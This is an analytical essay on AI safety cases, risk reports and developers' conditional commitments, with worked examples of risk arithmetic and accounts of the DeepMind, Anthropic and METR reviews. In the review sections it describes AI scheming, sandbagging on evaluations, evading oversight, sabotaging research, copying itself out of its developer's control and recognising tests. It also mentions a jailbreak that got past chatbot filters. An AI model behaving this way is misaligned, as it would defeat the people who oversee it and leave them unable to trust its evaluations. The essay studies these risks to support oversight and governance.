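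Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of novices give up after 30 days and 10% persist for 180. If safeguards make each day's worth of help take six days to get, a novice who persists for 180 days gets only as far as they would have in 30 days with an unrestricted chatbot.

| | Chance of success after 30 days | After 180 days | Average across all novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
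| Chatbot without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.2% |

The chatbot raises the average chance of success by 2.7 percentage points without safeguards and by 0.1 with them. But if a fifth of novices persisted instead of a tenth, the added risk with safeguards would double. Nobody has good data on how long such people persist, so the developer has to use experts' estimates. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It still helps, because a reviewer can see which estimate matters most and argue about it.

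The safeguards may also fail suddenly. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues assumed that a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the threshold because a novice would still need a long time to succeed. Correcting the problem within one month was therefore fast enough, but it would be too slow for a harm that an attacker could cause in days. The developer also has to learn about the jailbreak, so the template keeps the red team working after release. A way past Fable 5's filters came to light within days of its release.

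### How doubt adds up

The top claim in the example depends on all of the supporting claims being true, so small doubts add up. Claims are independent if learning that one is false doesn't change how likely the others are to be true. If three necessary claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. With ten such claims, it is about 60%.

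The claims in a real safety case are rarely independent. A reviewer who doesn't know how they are related can add up each claim's chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false can't exceed that total. If each of ten claims has a 5% chance of being false, the total is 50%, so the chance that all ten are true is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two claims would ever be false together, and as high as 95% if they would all be false in the same circumstances.

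| Necessary claims, each 95% likely | All true if independent | Guaranteed minimum | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |

Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with a fragment of a safety case about computer attacks. The fragment had only seven parts, but each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the whole fragment. They doubt that anyone can honestly be that sure of claims about the future, and a full case would have many more parts.

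A model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 60% chance that the argument holds does not mean a 40% chance of disaster. But doubt about the argument matters when the target is very strict. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and that if it is, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. Those two figures alone give a risk of one in 20,000, 500 times the one-in-ten-million limit in the sample case from Buhl and colleagues. A developer with only 95% confidence in its argument can't credibly claim to meet that limit.

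A safety case is much stronger when a second, independent argument supports the same claim. If either argument would be enough on its own and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But independent arguments are hard to find. For example, the same disguised request might get past both a filter and a model's own training to refuse, even though the two may seem separate.

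### Keeping the case current

A safety case covers one version of a system in one setting. The 1992 offshore regulations required operators to revise their safety cases and to run their platforms as those cases described.

The sample case from Buhl and colleagues has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond that, the developer needs a new case. As with testing schedules, a limit based only on dates would be too loose if progress sped up.

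When a developer updates a model, the tree shows which parts of the case it has to redo. If the developer gives the chatbot more training and a web browser, it has to repeat the ability tests and the attacks on the safeguards, and experts have to check whether the browser opens up routes to harm that the old test requests did not cover. An earlier study of how easily a banned user can open a new account still applies if the identity checks haven't changed. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against reusing more than this. Even good test results from an old version may provide no evidence about the parts that have changed.

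Changes outside the model, such as a new jailbreak or cheaper laboratory equipment, can also suddenly make a claim false. Buhl and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose measurements that would show when a claim is no longer true, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and to track them after release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose that regulators approve a system only for a fixed period, have auditors monitor it, and be able to withdraw approval early.

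### A proposal to rebuild AI safety cases

Safety engineers have criticised the way AI researchers borrowed their method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and that engineers there and elsewhere develop a case from the first design until they retire the system. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

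The criticism fits Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, who focus on deployment decisions. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the case during development and update it as long as the model is in use. The criticism also applies to the worked example above, because none of the claims in the table addresses whether the developer could have removed dangerous material from the training data, which might have made the filters less important.

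Under the proposal, a developer would first list the events that could cause harm and keep a log of them. It would then remove the causes where possible, reduce the remaining risks, and name a person responsible for accepting what is left or paying for more work. For biological weapons, the developer would start with the training data, then train the model to refuse, and add protections for requests that still get through. The safety case would explain these decisions in order and cover development, release and later monitoring. OpenAI's call in September 2026 for safety documentation before continuing frontier training runs is broadly similar.

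Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues that outside experts write a "risk case", arguing that a system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. The idea came from the inquiry into the fatal 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, and Feakins and colleagues note that the defence ministry later rejected it. But Bloomfield and Rushby, who also come from the safety engineering tradition, recommend something very similar, which is to write a case for the opposite of the top claim. Having someone whose job is to look for flaws matters more than what the exercise is called.

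The proposal is sensible but still an outline. Its example draws on published research, not on records from the development of a real model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the numerical methods from older industries may not work for AI, and that AI developers lack the detailed standards that carmakers can follow. They also suggest applying the offshore industry's test of what is "reasonably practicable", which compares the cost of a precaution with the size of the risk, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of the worst AI risks.

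It is also unclear who should accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced a model's rate of scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest the developer might accept the risk that is left. But a rate just under 1% could still mean many incidents in a model with millions of users, and most of the people at risk would have had no say. An offshore operator was also responsible for its risks, but it could not run a new platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

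## Do safety cases hold up under outside review?

On September 2, 2006, a British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the defence ministry had produced a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

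Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented it. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ supported BAE Systems' work without reading its reports.

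Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that supports that conclusion and overlook the rest, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She says engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

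Defenders of safety cases reply that the writers can list defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and that an independent team can challenge the argument. Both should reduce the bias, but the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser. Outside review helps only if the reviewers do the work, can see the evidence and are free to report what they find.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

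In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as good as the best humans at evading oversight, which it called stealth, to cause such harm. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and how people are monitoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both. This is an inability argument, and its conclusion follows if severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one.

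In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues followed Leveson's recommendation that reviewers try to show a system is unsafe, and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They worked mostly from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its top claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then worked out how the model could cause harm, searched for defeaters and wrote three counter-cases against important parts of the argument.

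The reviewers had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define severe harm, so they chose their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion or killed at least 100 people. The safety case also did not explain which teams would use the model or for what, although Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it only as research.

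Barrett and colleagues' most damaging finding concerns DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples in which one bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

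The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, so CrowdStrike is the better example. DeepMind could also answer that both incidents were accidents, and that a saboteur would have to cause the damage on purpose without arousing suspicion. But if an honest mistake can get past the checks, a deliberate one that looks honest might too, and producing it may take much less stealth than the best humans have.

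The test results were also weaker evidence than they first appeared. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use, where it might have other tools and more accumulated information. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers, who included Bloomfield, also tried weighing the evidence with the kind of formula that he and Rushby recommend. They found that the exercise made them think carefully, but the results were not directly useful.

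None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Some of the faults were departures from the reviewers' preferred notation, and they judged what may have been a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. The doubtful claim about stealth was easy to find because DeepMind had stated it clearly. A vaguer document would have given the reviewers less to criticize, and they worry that public criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all.

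A single round of review took about four months of full-time work, not counting any reply from DeepMind or further response from the reviewers. A company that releases several models a year would probably want a faster process. Barrett and colleagues suggest that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

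### What is in a risk report?

Anthropic introduced risk reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, with a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic intends the reports to contain facts about the models, ways the models could cause harm, evidence, mitigations, an analysis of the risk and reviews of past decisions.

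Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the risks, as of July 15, from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had become too good for its best tests to measure further progress.

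The section on misalignment comes closest to a safety case. Anthropic describes eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or copying itself out of the company's control. It then divides misalignment into three kinds. The risk from each is roughly the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the chance that Anthropic fails to stop that harm.

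| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, already observed | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in some situations | Low (combined rating with harm) | Low (combined rating with chance) | Low |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. Anthropic treats the lack of evidence for serious hidden misalignment as a reason to think there is none, which makes sense only if its tests and monitoring would probably have found it. As a hypothetical example, a reviewer might start with a 10% suspicion that a model is misaligned. Finding nothing would reduce that suspicion to about 0.6% if monitoring catches misaligned models 95% of the time, but only to about 7% if it catches them 30%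 of the time.

Anthropic admits that this is a weak point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more often, and understand its monitoring better, than researchers believe.

A risk report falls short of a full safety case. It rates the risk as "low" without setting a numerical limit for the company to meet, such as the one-in-ten-million chance in the sample case from Buhl and colleagues. It describes all the models as of one date and does not justify a particular decision. Anthropic published the August report more than two months after releasing Mythos 5 to its partners, and the report does not cover Opus 5, which came out after the July cutoff. The report also does not need a regulator's acceptance.

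A risk report does have one advantage over a safety case, because it gives a company more room to include bad news. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists some of the lapses Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

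### What METR found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since a 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR published four more reviews in 2026.

| Review | Subject | What METR had from Anthropic | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Disagreement over how well the alignment tests would detect misalignment |
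| May | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Some non-public material | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion |
| October | Misalignment in the models of July 15 | The internal version of the risk report | Evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November | Automated research by the models of July 15 | The private report and extensive internal data | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

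The March review also criticised the rigour of Anthropic's reasoning. METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how reliably misalignment would show up in its alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model has harmful aims.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it was small, its answer options were coarse, and its questions were hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone.

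METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR's November study of Anthropic suggested that this was already happening. A reviewer who checked only the facts in the original argument would have missed this omission, which was the most important one.

The October review of the August risk report is the most worrying of the four. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

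That makes the agreement about the rating much less reassuring, because an argument that relies on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen. In its spring risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. By August, its rating for misalignment was "low". If the models' abilities keep growing and the evidence about their alignment doesn't improve, METR will eventually have no good reason to agree.

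### Redactions and dependence

Anthropic removes some text from its public reports because it could help people misuse a model or is commercially sensitive. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether removing it was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR also interviewed staff, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This arrangement is sensible because a trusted reviewer can judge whether a company had a good reason to hide something, which the public can't do.

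A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit the underlying data.

Missing evidence can make a developer look safer than it is. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

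Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Those terms are better because readers can learn that important evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the conclusions that depend on it.

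METR also depends on the companies it assesses. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that they have provided access and tokens (the units used to measure model use) for its research. Mother Jones reports that companies decide how much access such groups get. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but a company can usually withdraw access it has granted.

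METR has published harsh criticism, which suggests that this dependence has not silenced it. But a company might still be able to hide a problem from METR, which warned after the 2025 pilot that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. The team that examined DeepMind's safety case was freer to criticise but had almost no private evidence. It recommends that developers at least disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

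In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could choose friendly reviewers and nobody would know. Detailed publication would also let competitors copy each other's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss in private. But, as Anthropic argued about its redactions, publishing some evidence could also speed up competitors' research.

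### Are safety cases worth the effort?

Joshua Clymer, who helped develop safety cases for AI, expects them to be valuable mostly because they help researchers think more clearly. Working on them drew Clymer's attention to misbehaviour that is too rare to show up in tests but common enough to happen in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn hostile in unusual circumstances and then persuade the other copies. Someone who has to defend the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use is more likely to think of this possibility.

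The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects the opposite effect on researchers, for much the same reason as Leveson. He also worries about tests that companies would cite if the results were good but not act on if they were bad. Such tests can support a safety case without making anyone safer. He would prefer researchers to look for clear evidence of danger and analyse risks that companies are likely to take anyway.

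Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few studies show whether safety cases work in any industry, although practitioners mostly think they do and British industry treats them as good practice. Catastrophes are too rare for a simple comparison of accident rates to settle the question. Safety cases can also create false confidence, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft did. They take a lot of work, and in the nuclear industry they can run to hundreds of pages and go through very slow reviews. Clymer thinks AI companies could write comprehensive cases now, but that publishing them would take more work than the benefit would justify.

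For this reason, Clymer and Greenblatt both prefer risk reports in the near term. Clymer also thinks they are politically easier to get adopted, because a company can report a serious risk without having to stop. Letting companies continue despite a serious risk is also the main weakness of these reports. Cotra thinks even the current discussion of verification is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. On this view, outside investigators should spend less time checking companies' arguments and more time producing their own evidence.

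Experience in 2026 supports Cotra on the need for evidence, but also supports keeping the structure of a safety case. METR's main complaints were about weak or missing evidence, which a better diagram would not have fixed. But the reviewers of DeepMind's case found its weakest claim with hardly any private information, because DeepMind had set out the argument step by step. Anthropic's August report already does both by organising its evidence under explicit claims.

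Neither approach does much about careless developers. Greenblatt expects safety cases to have a fairly small effect on companies' behaviour, especially at the less responsible ones, and doubts that a company would voluntarily slow down because it couldn't write a convincing case. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks the field spends too much time on plans that assume companies will make major sacrifices for safety. A law could require safety cases from every developer, but a regulator would need the expertise to recognise a bad one and the power to block a release. Otherwise, a careless company could submit a case as empty as the Nimrod's and carry on.

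## How does a conditional commitment work?

With a conditional commitment, a developer decides in advance what it will do about a model it hasn't built yet, whereas a safety case supports a decision about a model that already exists. In the standard form, which Holden Karnofsky gives in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, the developer states that a model with capability X needs mitigations Y and commits to delaying release or further development until those mitigations are ready. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He hoped companies would try such commitments voluntarily, so that regulators could later adopt whatever worked.

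### Why make the promise conditional?

Conditional commitments appeal to people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protecting a model from terrorists costs $100 million a year, and testing whether it could help them costs $2 million. A sceptic sees a 5% chance that the dangerous ability will appear next year, and a worried colleague sees an 80% chance. Requiring the protections immediately would cost $100 million whoever is right. Both can accept a conditional rule, which requires the protections only if the tests find the ability. The sceptic expects to pay $7 million, the cost of the tests plus 5% of $100 million. The colleague expects to pay $82 million and to have the protections when they matter.

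The compromise is harder when a mitigation takes a long time to build, because the developer has to start work before the capability appears. But these cases most need a commitment. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves conditional commitments for risks that need difficult mitigations, since a developer can adopt easy ones immediately. He also looks for very large potential damage, such as a real possibility of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion.

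With a commitment, testers also have a definite question to answer, and security staff know what they have to build. Commitments work less well for harms that accumulate through many small incidents. Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for those harms and respond as they appear.

### The parts of a commitment

The sample below adapts an example from the Carnegie Endowment primer. Karnofsky supplied the description of the novice, the 10% figure and the two mitigations. The other details are illustrative.

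| Part | Sample commitment |
|---|---|
| Threshold | With the model's advice, someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience, has more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. |
| Test | Novices attempt ten harmless laboratory tasks, as hard as the real ones, with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. A second group works without the model. |
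| Safety margin | The developer estimates that novices would complete about eight tasks if the model had reached the threshold. It acts unless it can show, with 95% confidence, that they complete fewer than four on average. |
| Required mitigation | A skilled red team can't get the dangerous advice out of the public version, and terrorists would be highly unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. |
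| Fallback | Until both mitigations are in place, the developer doesn't release the model or train a more capable one. |
| Escape clause | The developer may relax the mitigations if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. It must publish its evidence and remain stricter than the rival. |
| Power to amend | The board may change the commitment after 60 days' public notice, but the change doesn't apply to any model already in testing. |

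Karnofsky's own fallback is stricter in one respect, because a developer that can't secure such a model may not even store it.

The test is the hardest part to get right. Harmless proxy tasks in a laboratory come closest to the real danger, but they are slow and expensive. To design cheaper tests, Karnofsky suggests having a human expert play the part of a future AI model and advise novices by text message. Testers can then turn the points where novices get stuck into questions for a real model. Most tests at the time were simpler still and asked models about chemistry and biology. A model that fails such questions is probably a poor adviser, but one that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous.

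### Three possible results

Suppose both groups complete about one task on average, and the 95% range for the group with the model runs from zero to two. The model clearly passes, so the developer can release it without the extra mitigations. If the testers did a poor job of bringing out the model's abilities, nothing later in the commitment will correct the mistake.

If novices complete nine tasks with the model and one without it, the model has clearly failed. The safety margin no longer matters, and whether the developer can release the model depends on the required mitigation. If the red team can't get past the safeguards and the weights are secure, the developer can still release it. If the red team does get past them, the fallback applies and the release has to wait. But if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the escape clause may let the developer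 release the model anyway.

An ambiguous result might be an average of 3.5 tasks, with a 95% range from two to five. The best estimate is below four, but the developer can't show that the true figure is, so it has to act under the sample commitment. If the wording were "the developer acts if tests show an average of four or more", the developer wouldn't have to act on the same result. The two wordings differ in where they place the burden of proof, which is easy to overlook when reading a commitment but determines what happens in ambiguous cases.

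In August 2026, early test results for OpenAI's model Astra were so strong that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, its precautions would have started more than three weeks later.

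### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic organised its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the protections a model with those abilities would need. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. For these, Anthropic promised security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights and would make theft expensive even for a state. It also promised strong measures against misuse, including a time limit for responding to jailbreaks. It left the higher levels for later.

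The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that a model speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI tracks a risk this closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

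Google's Frontier Safety Framework of April 2026 sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", for misuse and for automated AI research. A model that reaches one needs a safety case before external release. The framework also recommends a level of security for each threshold, but allows Google to accept less, for example if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

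| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
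| Fallback | Pause release and development as needed | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No external release until Google judges the remaining risk acceptable. Further development requires adequate security |
| Escape clause | Only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival's model reaches the threshold without comparable ones | No separate clause, but Google considers rivals' public models when judging its own risk |

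All three companies compare a model with a fixed starting point, which prevents a gradual increase in risk from going unnoticed. If a rule instead compared each new model with the best one already available, and applied only when risk rose by more than 25%, five releases that each raised risk by 20% would make it about 2.5 times as high without the rule ever applying. But OpenAI and Google reintroduce this moving comparison when they take rivals' models into account.

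OpenAI sets stricter conditions than Google for lowering its safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that a rival has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Google doesn't promise to announce when a comparison with rivals has affected its decision. Karnofsky's suggested clause applies earlier, when a developer that doesn't follow the commitments is close to building a more capable model. Under any of these versions, the least careful developer at the frontier can lead all the others to lower their standards.

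In April 2025, OpenAI had also not yet specified which safeguards a Critical model would need, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios reported on August 18, 2026, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The company had a threshold and a fallback, but it had to work out much of the required mitigation under pressure. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already argued that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves the company to decide what is sufficient.

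### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from trusted outsiders such as its own government, and explain how it chose those thresholds. It would also describe its mitigations and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. That promise made no exception for competition, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody had the power to enforce them.

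Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR could find twelve published policies, which it compared on nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Mitigations for deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
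| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company planned for changes to its policy, but a third of them did not say when they would stop development. Only six policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, so the count of companies that say when they would stop development is out of date.

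The counts also don't show how much the commitments differ in strength. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, while the chipmaker NVIDIA mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Elon Musk's company xAI set unusually precise limits for release. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. Anyone can check whether a model meets a numerical limit, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on the honesty test would still meet this one.

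### Can thresholds drift?

Companies revise their thresholds often. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a less demanding category, partly because it couldn't fully study them without classified information. OpenAI had real reasons for these changes, but Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Karnofsky included persuasion in his list of six candidate thresholds.

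Karnofsky defends early thresholds as educated guesses, much as he defends early safety requirements in general. Revisions can also make a policy stricter. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels, which require proportionate mitigations for significant risks below its critical levels. A change deserves more suspicion when it comes just as a model approaches the threshold, and companies could reduce that suspicion by explaining their choices. In 2024, Karnofsky noted that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them.

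### Can tests miss a dangerous ability?

Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, because someone may later find a better prompt or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that almost never refuse requests, gives them the best available supporting software, and treats each result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

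Karnofsky also suggests defining a "limit eval" for each threshold, the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. In one example, the model guides an amateur through an entire safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A model that does well might still be harmless in practice, but testers have no harder test that could show this, so the developer should assume that the model may well be dangerous and add the mitigations.

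This is a good rule for interpreting results, but it doesn't make the tests faster, and Anthropic's laboratory studies had already proved too slow. A developer that can't finish a limit eval in time has to rely on its safety margin and on a burden of proof that favours caution.

### Does a costly trigger discourage honesty?

The more a company loses by declaring that a model has reached a threshold, the more reason it has to interpret ambiguous results as below the threshold. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on safeguards and release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members and can decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision.

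Astra is evidence against the objection, because OpenAI announced an uncertain result that delayed its own research. But it is only one case, and outsiders were already watching closely. The announcement followed the breach at Hugging Face, which a different model had caused. OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra result as reasons for its slowdown, so the threshold may have had less influence than it seems. A company may also benefit from announcing that its new model is exceptionally powerful.

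A less drastic fallback makes a company more likely to admit that a model has reached a threshold, because it would lose one feature and not the whole product. The Anthropic policy that METR examined in December 2025 allowed temporary measures if they gave the same level of protection and were quicker to put in place. For example, Anthropic could switch to a weaker model for one subject, as it later did with the filters on Fable 5. It would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if such measures were not enough. But choosing the temporary measures gives executives another decision they can make in their own favour.

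### Does a promise bind if its author can rewrite it?

OpenAI changes its framework through the same process it uses for decisions about individual models, so the leaders the commitment is supposed to restrain can also change it. A developer that finds a condition too burdensome can publish a new version of its framework instead of breaking its promise or using an escape clause.

Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulators would eventually have to be stricter than the companies were with themselves. In the meantime, he valued the promises as experiments. On that view, the freedom to revise them is useful, because a company that could never correct a bad test would probably promise very little.

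That is a good defence of changing tests and schedules, but a much weaker one of removing the fallback, which is there for when the promise becomes hard to keep. A company could allow quick changes to the tests but require a notice period and outside approval for any change that weakens the fallback. It could also exempt models already in testing from the changes, as the sample commitment does.

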